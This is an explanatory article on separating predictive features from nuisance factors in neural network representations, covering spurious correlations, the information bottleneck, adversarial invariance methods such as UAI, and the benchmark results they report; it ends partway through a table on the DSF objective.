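# Separating predictive features from nuisance factors in neural networks

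## Predictive features, nuisance factors and the information a representation keeps

A neural network classifier is trained on inputs paired with the right answers. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until most of its answers on those examples are right, but it does not determine how the network reaches them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a network that must tell cows from penguins in photographs. Most cows stand on grass and most penguins near snow, so the network can get nearly every training photograph right from the ground alone. A network that does this will mistake a cow in a snowy field for a penguin.

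The photograph is the input, x, and the answer the network must predict is the target, y. The animal's shape is a predictive feature. The ground under the animal is a nuisance factor, n, meaning a property of the input that should not affect the prediction. From the input, the network computes a list of numbers called the representation, z, which its last layer uses to make the prediction. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines as a correlation that we do not expect to hold in the future as it did in the past.

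Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to learn an invariant representation, in which z carries no information about n. The other is to split z into a part z_p for predictive features and a part z_n for nuisances, and to predict from z_p only. Both remedies require some basis for treating the grass as the nuisance and the cow's shape as the feature, because grass and shape are both associated with the label "cow" in the training photographs. That basis may be a nuisance annotation (a recorded value of n for each training example) or a comparison between datasets that differ in how strongly grass and cows are associated. Sometimes it is only an assumption about what nuisances are like.

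Which property counts as a nuisance depends on the classifier's task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of bird photographs, where the habitat is a nuisance if the task is to sort birds by their bodies, and the body is a nuisance if the task is to sort them by habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature appearing only on the waterbird photographs. Better sampling can remove the second kind of correlation but not the first.

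### Why ordinary training picks up the nuisance

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network f with the smallest average error on the N training examples:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The nuisance n does not appear in the formula. As a result, according to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the trained network relies on n when n and y are strongly correlated and n is easier to learn than the predictive feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the nuisance can also be the better guide to the target within the training data if the predictive feature is noisier. A network that ignored the nuisance would then have a higher training error.

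The two surveys differ in how they define a spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues require the spurious attribute to occur with more than one class, so some penguins, for example, must also stand on grass. In the other survey's view, a correlation without exceptions can also be spurious. This seems right, and such correlations are the hardest case. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no penguin does, the examples cannot show whether the designers meant the network to recognize the animal or the grass.

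Researchers first studied this problem in small networks, but it also occurs in large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues 124 spurious correlations for these models. In one example, a model judges a person to be wet because the person is near a lake.

### Independent and correlated nuisances

The word "nuisance" covers two situations that call for different treatment. A nuisance can be independent of the target. For example, if each image of a handwritten digit is rotated by a random angle, knowing the angle doesn't help predict the digit. A nuisance can also be correlated with the target in the training data, as the ground behind a cow is in photographs used to train a classifier. Knowing the ground then helps a great deal in predicting the label.

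The two nuisances therefore cause different failures. A network can't lower its training error by using the angle alone, except by fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Failures with this kind of nuisance come mostly from values absent from the training data, such as a new angle or, in the face-recognition example in *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), new lighting. Using the grass does lower training error, and more photographs from the same source will not change that.

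Puli and colleagues give the correlated situation an exact form. They consider a family of distributions whose members, indexed by D, all factor in the same way:

p_D(y, n, x) = p(y) · p_D(n | y) · p(x | n, y)

From left to right, the factors are the probability of an animal, of a background given the animal, and of a picture given both. Only the middle factor changes from one member of the family to another. For example, cows may stand on grass 95% of the time in one country and 40% in another, while a cow on grass looks the same in both. If the nuisance is independent of the animal, the middle factor is p(n). Puli and colleagues show that when the nuisance and the label are correlated, the best predictor for one member of the family can do worse on another member than a predictor that ignores the input.

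Authors do not agree on the vocabulary. Jaiswal and colleagues use "nuisance" only for factors independent of y and call the correlated ones "biasing"; they argue that a method without nuisance annotations can discard only the independent ones. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, also define a nuisance as something that affects x but is independent of y, but they recommend invariance as a protection against spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training set. The two statements are consistent if the correlations arise by chance in a finite sample. Readers may assume that the theory also guarantees protection against correlations that persist beyond the sample, such as cows usually appearing on grass, but it does not.

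### Entropy and mutual information

In information theory, the entropy H(a) of a quantity a measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. If a has k equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ k, so a digit with ten equally likely values has an entropy of 3.32 bits and an angle with five has 2.32 bits. The digit and angle are independent, so their joint entropy is the sum, 5.64 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

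I(a;b) = H(a) − H(a|b) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The term H(a|b) is the uncertainty about a that remains once b is known, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If a representation records only whether a digit is odd or even, five digits remain possible. The remaining uncertainty is 2.32 bits, so I(z;y) is 3.32 − 2.32 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

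I(y;n) is therefore 0 for the rotated digits but positive for the animals. If there are equal numbers of cows and penguins, and 95% of each are on their usual ground, the ground provides 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to identify the animal.

A representation z is invariant to a nuisance n if I(z;n) = 0. In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, another 2017 paper, Achille and Soatto add that an invariant z can still vary from picture to picture, even at random, as long as the variation gives no information about n. They also explain why they define a nuisance by I(y;n) = 0 rather than by the seemingly natural condition I(y;n|x) = 0, under which n adds nothing about the target y once the picture x is known. If the picture already determines the target, every variable meets that second condition, including the target itself.

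### The information bottleneck

A picture contains far more than the answer to any one question about it, and a natural idea is to make the network throw the rest away. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave this idea its standard form, starting from the compression of signals. The transcript of a spoken sentence has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can compress the recording enormously. Someone who wants to identify the speaker must keep other parts of it. Tishby and colleagues therefore let a second variable, the target y, determine what is relevant in x. The information bottleneck is the problem

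maximise I(z;y) subject to I(z;x) ≤ C

where C is a cap, in bits, on everything that z retains about the input. They write it as the minimisation of I(z;x) − β I(z;y), in which β sets the price of a bit about the target against a bit of storage, and they note that fixing the storage or fixing the relevant information leads to the same trade-off. Achille and Soatto put the weight on the other term, minimising H(y|z) + β I(z;x), so a large β means weak compression in the older paper and strong compression in theirs.

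The network computes z only from x, perhaps with some random noise, so z cannot contain more information about the target y than x does: I(z;y) ≤ I(x;y). *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, derives this limit from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal creates no new information about its source. A representation that reaches the limit, with I(z;y) = I(x;y), is sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(z;x).

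The bottleneck takes only a target and a cap on how much information the representation keeps. It doesn't use the nuisance n, so any nuisances it removes don't have to be specified in advance.

### A bound on what is left of the nuisance

Achille and Soatto proved that, under certain conditions, it does remove them. Let z be a sufficient representation and n a nuisance independent of y that influences z only through the input. Their bound is

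I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The left side is the information the representation keeps about the nuisance. The right side is the total information it keeps about the input, minus the information needed to predict the target. The proof takes four steps.

1. I(z;x) ≥ I(z; y,n). Target and nuisance reach z only by way of x, so by the data processing inequality z holds at least as much about x as about the two of them together.
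2. I(z; y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n). This is the chain rule: what z tells about the pair is what it tells about n, plus what it tells about y to someone who already knows n.
3. I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;y). Written out, the left side is H(y|n) − H(y|z,n). Because n is independent of y, the first term is H(y). The second term is at most H(y|z), since an extra piece of knowledge cannot raise uncertainty on average. The difference is therefore at least H(y) − H(y|z), which is I(z;y).
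4. I(z;y) = I(x;y), because z is sufficient.

Together these give I(z;x) ≥ I(z;n) + I(x;y), and moving one term across gives the bound.

If each image in the rotated-digit example determines its digit, then I(x;y) = 3.32 bits. If a sufficient representation z retains only 3.32 bits about the image, all of them are about the digit and none are about the angle. If z retains 4.32 bits, it can contain at most one of the 2.32 bits about the angle. It may contain less, since the extra bit could record the thickness of the pen stroke instead. But z must contain some nuisance information, because Achille and Soatto also show that some independent nuisance always exists for which the bound is an equality, up to a gap no larger than H(y|x), which is zero here. This nuisance can be thought of as everything in the image except the digit. In this setting, a sufficient representation is therefore invariant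 to all independent nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

The bound depends on both of its conditions. Without sufficiency, the fourth step fails. A representation that stored only the angle would retain 2.32 bits about the image, well under a cap of 3.32, and would be useless. The upper bound on its information about the angle would then be 2.32 − 3.32 = −1 bit, which is impossible. Achille and Soatto state the result for "any representation" in their paper on control, and in that form it is false. In practice, a cap removes the nuisance only if the network also learns the target well.

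Without independence, the third step fails. In the earlier example of cows and penguins, with 95 in 100 on their usual ground, if z is only the animal's name, it retains 1 bit about the picture. All of that bit is about the target, so the right side of the bound is zero. But z also carries 0.71 bits about the ground, because the animal's name helps predict the ground. Steps 1 and 2 still hold and give the weaker bound I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y|n). Its right side is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which is correct but does not keep information about the ground out of z. Compression alone does not make a representation keep the animal rather than the grass when both predict the answer.

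### Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds

Two datasets built to have a correlated nuisance factor recur throughout this literature. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) still used both and described them as widely used benchmarks in the field.

Arjovsky and colleagues made Coloured MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They assign a binary target of 0 to the digits 0–4 and 1 to the digits 5–9, then flip it in 25% of cases, so even a model that recognises every digit can predict the target from the digit with only 75% accuracy. They then colour each image red or green according to the resulting target, with an error rate that depends on the environment, meaning a set of data collected under one particular relation between target and nuisance. The colour disagrees with the target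 in 20% and 10% of images in the two training environments, and in 90% of images in the test environment.

In training, colour predicts the target better than the shape of the digit does, with an average accuracy of 85% against 75%. Colour carries about 0.39 bits of information about the target, and shape about 0.19 bits. A network with ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies, which contain no colour information, reached 73.0% in the test environment. The 25% of flipped targets make the dataset an unusually severe test, because in most real problems the intended feature is not so much less predictive than the accidental one.

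Waterbirds is closer to a real photograph collection. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of the photographs of an existing bird dataset and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The target is whether the bird is a waterbird (a gull or a mallard, for example) or a landbird. In the training set 95% of each type appear on the matching background. Landbirds are much more numerous, so the four combinations are very unequal in size. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses the dataset to illustrate a licensing scheme for AI models, gives the shares:

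| Bird | Background | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 73% |
| Waterbird | Water | 22% |
| Landbird | Water | 4% |
| Waterbird | Land | 1% |

The last row covers 56 of the 4,795 images. In the test set, by contrast, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

Average accuracy hides failure on such data. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images drawn in the training proportions, and wrong on every waterbird in a forest. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of target and nuisance. The background-only classifier scores zero. Sagawa and colleagues gave a ResNet-50, a common image network, ordinary training until it fitted the training images perfectly. Its average test accuracy was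 97.3%, weighted by the training proportions to undo the balancing of the test set, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy is very sensitive to the details of training. After a single pass through the data, it was only 6.7%, while the average was already 93.8%. Any comparison with "ordinary training" on Waterbirds therefore depends on which version of ordinary training was used.

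Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the nuisance factor in each test image, even if the method being tested is never given this information. A vision-language model can be told about the nuisance in its prompt. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives Qwen3-VL-Thinking the Waterbirds images and instructs it to ignore the background, so the prompt's writer must already have identified the background as the nuisance.

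### What a probe measures

Accuracy measures how a network behaves but not what its representation contains. To study the representation, researchers freeze the network and add a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from z, here the nuisance factor. On the rotated digits, random guessing among the five angles is right 20% of the time. If the probe is clearly more accurate than that on images it was not trained on, the representation carries information about the angle.

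The probe's result gives a lower bound on the information z holds about the angle. If L is the probe's average loss on new images, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true angle, then I(z;n) is at least H(n) − L. For five equally likely angles, a loss of 1.32 bits shows that z holds at least 1 bit about the angle. If the probe performs at chance level, z may hold no information about the angle, or it may hold it in a form that a small classifier cannot read but a larger one might. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network's last layer uses this information.

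Probing for a nuisance factor can also mislead when the nuisance is correlated with the label. On images in the Waterbirds training proportions, a probe given only the type of bird could predict the background correctly 95% of the time, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the representation encodes the background. *SwordBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with linear concept vectors, which are directions in the representation meant to represent a single property such as "land". Background vectors fitted on randomly sampled images aligned with features of the bird. To avoid this, *SwordBench* held the type of bird fixed, contrasting landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land. This method requires a nuisance annotation for every image in the comparison.

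## Separation by competition between prediction and reconstruction

Early methods for removing a particular nuisance relied on recorded values of it, such as the angle of a rotated digit or the lighting on a face. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a method, UAI, that trains on inputs and targets without any values of n. UAI makes two tasks compete, predicting the target and reconstructing the input, and gives each task different access to the two parts of the representation. Jaiswal and colleagues reported that UAI removed nuisances better than methods that used full annotations.

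### Three methods that need nuisance annotations

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, started from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a representation z and then reconstructs the input from z. In their version, the VFAE, both the encoder (which computes z) and the decoder (which reconstructs x) also receive the nuisance n. If we leave out a second layer that ties z to the target, the objective is

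maximise E[log p(x|z,n)] − KL(q(z|x,n) ‖ p(z)) − β · MMD

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes any departure of z from a fixed bell curve that is the same for all inputs, so storing any information in z increases the penalty. Storing the lighting in z doesn't improve reconstruction, because the decoder already receives it as input. Still, z can retain some dependence on n, particularly when n and y are correlated. The third term, the maximum mean discrepancy, is meant to remove this dependence. It computes many features of z, averages them separately for each value of n, and measures the distance between the averages. With suitable features and enough data, that distance is zero only if z has the same distribution whatever the lighting.

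Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, replaced this fixed measure with a trained opponent. Their method, which later papers call CAI, has an encoder, a predictor of y, and an adversary that predicts n from z. The encoder and predictor minimise, and the adversary maximises,

E[γ log q(n|z) − log q(y|z)]

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary makes it possible to train all three at once. The layer passes z to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient returning to the encoder by a negative number, so the resulting update to the encoder makes the adversary's predictions worse. Xie and colleagues show that, against the best possible adversary, the encoder minimises H(y|z) − γ H(n|z). Since H(n) is fixed, this objective rewards keeping y predictable and penalises I(z;n). They also feed n to the encoder,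 which can then compensate for it, for example by brightening a photograph taken in poor light.

The adversary is a probe that trains alongside the network, so its loss gives only a lower bound on I(z;n), and pushing this floor down does not push the true value down. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derived a ceiling instead. If the encoder computes z from x alone, then I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|n). The last term equals H(x|n) − H(x|z,n), and any decoder that reconstructs x from z and n has an average loss of at least H(x|z,n). Therefore

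I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − H(x|n) + E[−log p(x|z,n)]

H(x|n) is a property of the data that training cannot change. Adding the other two terms to the information bottleneck, with weight λ, gives the objective of their method, the conditional variational information bottleneck (CVIB):

maximise I(z;y) − (β + λ) I(z;x) + λ E[log p(x|z,n)]

The network has to preserve information about the target and compress everything else, yet keep enough for a decoder to reconstruct the input. Because the decoder also receives the nuisance factor n directly, the network loses least by discarding information about n. CVIB needs n only during training, whereas the encoders of the VFAE and CAI, as first published, also take it as an input after training.

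### The five networks of UAI

UAI consists of an encoder, a predictor, a decoder and two adversaries. One pass through them goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the input x into two lists of numbers, z_p and z_n.
2. The predictor computes the target y from z_p and receives nothing else.
3. Dropout sets a random selection of the numbers in z_p to zero, a new selection each time.
4. The decoder reconstructs x from this damaged copy of z_p and the whole of z_n.
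5. One adversary predicts z_n from z_p, and the other predicts z_p from z_n.

The loss adds up three errors:

L = 100 · L_pred + 0.1 · L_dec + 1 · L_dis

L_pred is the predictor's error on y, L_dec is the reconstruction error, and L_dis grows as the adversaries' guesses improve. Jaiswal and colleagues found that these weights worked well on all their datasets.

Training alternates between updating the adversaries and updating the encoder, predictor and decoder. The adversaries get five updates for each update of the other networks, which stay frozen in the meantime, so that the adversaries' predictions keep up with the changing encoder. During these five updates, the adversaries learn from the true values of z_p and z_n. For the encoder's update, random numbers between −1 and 1 replace the true values. Jaiswal and colleagues explain in their longer 2019 paper that this is because noise is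 the best prediction of one of two independent quantities from the other. After training, only the encoder and the predictor are used.

The adversaries minimise squared error, and the best guess under squared error is the average of z_n for a given z_p. L_dis therefore does not penalise a dependence that changes the spread of z_n but not its average, so it can be as low as possible while I(z_p;z_n) is still above zero.

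### Noise and the balance between the tasks

To classify a rotated digit, the predictor needs only the digit's identity, but the decoder also needs the angle to reconstruct the image. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict how a scene will develop, formalizes the decoder's need for nuisance information. If an input consists of a signal s and a nuisance n, the reconstruction score splits into log p(s|z) + log p(n|s,z), and the second term is highest when z encodes n. *VJEPA* treats this as a reason to give up reconstruction. UAI makes use of it instead, because its representation has a separate part that can hold the nuisance.

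Dropout corrupts z_p before it reaches the decoder but leaves z_n intact, so reconstruction improves if the encoder stores the digit's angle in z_n. The digit's identity stays in z_p because the predictor needs it there, and the adversaries penalise a second copy in z_n.

Without the noise, z_p could hold the whole image and z_n could be empty. The predictor could then get the digit from z_p, the decoder could reconstruct the image from it, and the adversaries would fail because an empty z_n is unrelated to z_p. All three errors would be low even though the encoder had not separated the digit from the nuisance factors.

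The separation also depends on the balance between the first two weights. If prediction far outweighs reconstruction, UAI becomes an ordinary classifier, and z_p may contain any amount of nuisance besides what the target requires. If reconstruction far outweighs prediction, UAI becomes an autoencoder that stores everything in z_n and leaves z_p empty. Between these extremes, raising the reconstruction weight first moves nuisances out of z_p and later moves out the target's features too. Jaiswal and colleagues derived this for networks of unlimited capacity with perfectly independent halves, then tested it by raising the reconstruction weight from 0.000001 to 1 with the other two fixed. Accuracy on faces and on rotated digits rose and then fell.

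Based on the same curve, they recommend starting with a small reconstruction weight and increasing it for as long as prediction improves. Tuning UAI therefore requires no nuisance annotations either. The effect resembles that of an information bottleneck on z_p, though no term in the loss measures I(z_p;x).

The decoder may not be essential to the idea. *SplitJEPA* (2026) learns an invariant and a variant part without a decoder, but it relies on paired observations, which provide outside information about what stays the same.

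### Faces and chairs

The Extended Yale B dataset contains photographs of 38 people, lit from the front or from one of four corners. The target is the person and the nuisance is the direction of the light. The training set has 190 images, one per person and light direction, and the test set has 1,096. The Chairs dataset contains computer renderings of 1,393 chair types, each viewed from 31 directions and two heights. The target is the chair type and the nuisance is the viewing direction, grouped into front, left, right and back. Jaiswal and colleagues trained on every other direction and tested on those in between.

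The table combines the 2018 results with those the 2019 paper added. For each method, it shows how often the network predicts the target correctly and how often a probe, a two-layer network trained afterwards, recovers the nuisance from the part of the representation used for prediction. The first number should be high and the second close to chance, which is 0.20 for five equally common lighting directions and 0.25 for four equally common chair directions.

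| Method | Annotations | Person | Lighting | Chair type | Chair direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFAE | yes | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| CAI | yes | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| CVIB | yes | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary training | no | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| UAI without adversaries | no | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| UAI | no | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

UAI has the best result in every column. The nuisance information moved to the other half of the representation, z_n, where a probe recovered the lighting with an accuracy of 0.89 and the chair's direction with an accuracy of 0.73.

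The row for ordinary training, which uses only UAI's encoder and predictor, matches CAI almost exactly on both faces and chairs. With full annotations, CAI seems to have removed almost nothing that ordinary training would have kept. UAI did better than CAI, but CAI was a weak baseline. The VFAE was a stronger one on chairs, where it came within 0.02 of UAI on the target and 0.03 on the nuisance. The 2018 paper compared UAI only with CAI on that dataset.

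The lighting column also mixes results from different probes. The VFAE's 0.57 is the rounded result of logistic regression, a linear classifier, while Louizos and colleagues got 0.435 from the same representation with a random forest. UAI's 0.24 is lower than both, so the ranking is the same with either VFAE result, but the size of the gap depends on the probe. The standard split of the face dataset has no validation set, which is another reason for caution about small differences.

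Removing the adversaries from UAI has little effect on faces. Accuracy in predicting the person falls by 0.01, and the probe's accuracy in predicting the lighting rises by 0.04, so dropout and the competition between the two tasks produce nearly all the separation. On chairs, removing the adversaries lowers prediction accuracy by 0.05 and raises the probe's accuracy from 0.34 to 0.54.

### Digits at new angles and with new strokes

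Jaiswal and colleagues built MNIST-ROT by rotating handwritten digits by an angle chosen at random from 0°, ±22.5° and ±45°. They tested the networks on these angles and on ±55° and ±65°, which were not in the training data. They then tested the same networks on MNIST-DIL, in which the strokes have been thinned (erosion) or thickened (dilation). Nobody had annotated stroke thickness, so CAI was trained with annotations for the angle only.

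| Test | CAI | Ordinary training | UAI without adversaries | UAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, training angles | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| Digit, ±55° | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.856 |
| Digit, ±65° | 0.662 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| Probe for the angle | 0.384 | 0.586 | 0.409 | 0.338 |
| Digit, thinner strokes | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Digit, slightly thicker | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.958 |
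| Digit, thicker | 0.795 | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| Digit, much thicker | 0.519 | 0.534 | 0.550 | 0.606 |

At the training angles, UAI is barely more accurate than ordinary training. At ±55° it is three points more accurate, and the version without adversaries shows almost none of that improvement. As expected of an independent nuisance, rotation reduces accuracy at unseen angles. UAI only partly prevents this, and at ±65° it is still 28 points less accurate than at the training angles.

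z_p also contains some information about the angle. The probe's accuracy is 0.338, compared with 0.20 for chance. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on remaining uncertainty, z_p must contain at least 0.075 of the 2.32 bits about the angle. The corresponding minimum for ordinary training is 0.52 bits.

The stroke results show the risk of naming one nuisance and overlooking another. CAI, trained with the angle, did worse than ordinary training at all four thicknesses. The table in Jaiswal and colleagues' 2019 paper does not support their extension of this finding to annotated methods in general. A network with only the maximum mean discrepancy penalty beat ordinary training at three of the four thicknesses, and CVIB beat it on the thickest strokes (0.586 against 0.534). UAI did best at all four thicknesses, which is the stronger argument for a method that needs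 no list of nuisances.

The 2019 paper extends the argument to nuisances that are hard to list. Jaiswal and colleagues trained an image generator on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and used it to produce pictures of garments in unusual styles. On the most extreme of these, a model trained ordinarily on real pictures scored 0.640. Adding generated pictures to the training set accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.876, and using UAI on the enlarged set raised it to 0.889.

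### Reviews from another department

The last experiment in the 2018 paper uses Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and the nuisance is the category a review comes from. The network receives each review as counts of words and word pairs, and predicts whether the review is positive. Training on one category and testing on another gives twelve transfers. UAI was more accurate than both the VFAE and DANN on nine of them. DANN is an adversarial method that the 2019 paper treats as the same model as CAI.

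The margin was half a point or less on four of the nine that UAI won, and the VFAE was ahead by 2.5 to 2.8 points on the three that UAI lost. Average accuracy over all twelve is 79.0% for UAI, 78.4% for the VFAE and 76.3% for DANN. This is a respectable result for a method without annotations, but weak evidence about separation. Louizos and colleagues had already noticed on the same reviews that removing all information about the department does not guarantee better predictions.

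### What a fresh probe finds after adversarial training

The way adversaries fail probably explains much of why a method with annotations would remove less than one without them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets and used gradient reversal to remove information about the race of each tweet's author. (The race annotations were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words.) They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looks like complete removal.

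Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict race from z. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%. A probe on a network trained with no adversary at all had reached 64.5%, so the adversary had removed some of the information, but far from all of it. Networks that predicted whether a tweet mentions another user gave similar results:

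| Nuisance | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all of these cases the adversary's own accuracy was around 50%.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy at recovering race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but with ten the network no longer learned its main task. When Elazar and Goldberg used an 80/20 split to correlate race with sentiment, larger adversaries instead raised the probe's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

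The theory behind CAI assumes the best possible adversary at every moment. In practice the encoder keeps changing and the adversary is always a little behind, so the encoder can lower its loss by making n undetectable to that one adversary without erasing it. Moyer and colleagues found this on Adult, a census dataset about people's finances. Classifiers trained afterwards recovered the protected attribute with an accuracy of 0.888 from CAI's representation and 0.882 from the VFAE's, while always guessing the majority gives 0.675. Accuracy was lower from CVIB's representation, at 0.776, but still above the majority share. Xie and colleagues had reported accuracies close to the majority share on the same dataset, using logistic regression as the probe.

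*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, later re-examined the networks that predict mentions. It found that the probe generalised poorly to new tweets from the same source and to other kinds of text, which suggests that the probe had relied partly on quirks of the sample. The 59.7% on unseen tweets came from the sentiment network, so it does not directly contradict this result. The lesson about adversaries still holds, because the adversary had access to the same quirks and failed to detect them.

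Researchers still run into the problem. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) recovered supposedly suppressed attributes with a plain logistic regression, and describes this as most likely when the adversary is small or the attribute is correlated with the target. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studies representations from a language model that writes summaries. Adversarial training lowered a probe's accuracy on patients' recorded gender only from 0.769 to 0.700, with chance at 0.50. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) traces earlier adversaries' failures to find an attribute mainly to training difficulty rather than successful erasure.

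UAI also uses adversaries, but its reported figures come from a probe trained afterwards rather than from the adversaries' own scores, so they already account for much of this problem. A low figure does not necessarily mean that the model will perform better in use. On Waterbirds, for example, *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that a bottleneck made the background harder to read from the representation but did not raise worst-group accuracy.

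### The assumption that target and nuisance are independent

Jaiswal and colleagues derive UAI under a strong assumption about the data, although they write that it makes none. They divide the factors behind an input into those that are informative about y and those that are independent of y, and they treat only the independent ones as nuisances. The face, chair and digit datasets satisfy this assumption almost by construction, because each person appears in every light, each chair appears from every side, and the angle of each digit is random.

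The cows and penguins example does not satisfy this condition. If the encoder finds the split we want, with the animal in z_p and the ground in z_n, the two halves share the 0.71 bits from the earlier example, and L_dis penalises the encoder for it. Moving the ground into z_p with the animal removes that penalty without making prediction worse. Reconstruction gets slightly worse because of the dropout, but it has the smallest weight. L_dis therefore counts against the right split, and the other terms do little to favour it.

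This is also why Jaiswal and colleagues say that the method is not designed for fairness. In their example, a network predicts people's savings and should ignore their age. Age is correlated with savings in the data, so it counts as an informative factor. Nothing in the loss marks it as unwanted, so somebody has to supply that information.

In the 2019 version, Jaiswal and colleagues add a third adversary, which predicts an annotated factor n from z_p, and a fourth loss term, whose weight needs careful tuning for each dataset. The rest of UAI still handles independent nuisances without annotations. The new term works directly against prediction, because removing all information about n from z_p also removes whatever information n carries about y.

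On Adult, this version predicted savings with an accuracy of 0.84, and a probe recovered the protected attribute with an accuracy of 0.67, the share of the majority. On German, a set of 1,000 credit records, it predicted credit rating with an accuracy of 0.78, and the probe recovered gender with 0.80, again the majority share. The figures for rival methods on Adult call for some caution because they differ between papers. Jaiswal and colleagues give CVIB an accuracy of 0.69 on savings, while Moyer and colleagues had reported 0.842. The lower figure is below the 0.752 obtained by always guessing the majority. For the VFAE, Jaiswal and colleagues' probe recovered the attribute with 0.67, against 0.882 in Moyer and colleagues' experiment. The protected attribute also differs between papers. Several call it age, but Moyer and colleagues point out that the data preparation they all cite specifies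 gender.

Jaiswal and colleagues describe the German result as perfect invariance to gender, but a probe accuracy of 0.80 does not establish this. If some applicants had a 60% chance of belonging to the majority gender given their z_p, and others a 90% chance, the probe would do best by guessing the majority gender for everyone, and its accuracy would still be 0.80.

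## Separation by limiting information

*Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019) introduces DSF, which keeps UAI's decoder and its split into a predictive part, z_p, and a nuisance part, z_n. DSF replaces UAI's dropout with a direct penalty on the information z_p holds about the input, which UAI's loss does not measure. It uses no adversaries or nuisance annotations.

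### The objective

DSF starts from the information bottleneck, which in theory is enough to remove every independent nuisance. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is hard to optimise in practice, because the encoder must already separate the factors of an image well for compression to discard only the nuisances. They therefore give the nuisances a place of their own and maximise

J = α I(z_p;y) + I(x;{z_p,z_n}) − λ I(z_p;x) − γ I(z_p;z_n)

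The first term grows as z_p becomes more informative about the target. The second grows as the two parts together retain more of the input. The third applies a penalty of λ for every bit of information z_p holds about the input, useful or not, and the fourth applies a penalty of γ for every bit the two parts share.

Suppose that an image of a rotated digit consisted of nothing but the digit (3.32 bits) and the angle (2.32 bits). The encoder could then divide them in several ways:

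| z_p holds | z_n holds | J |
|---|---|---|
| digit | angle | 3.32α + 5.64 − 3.32λ |
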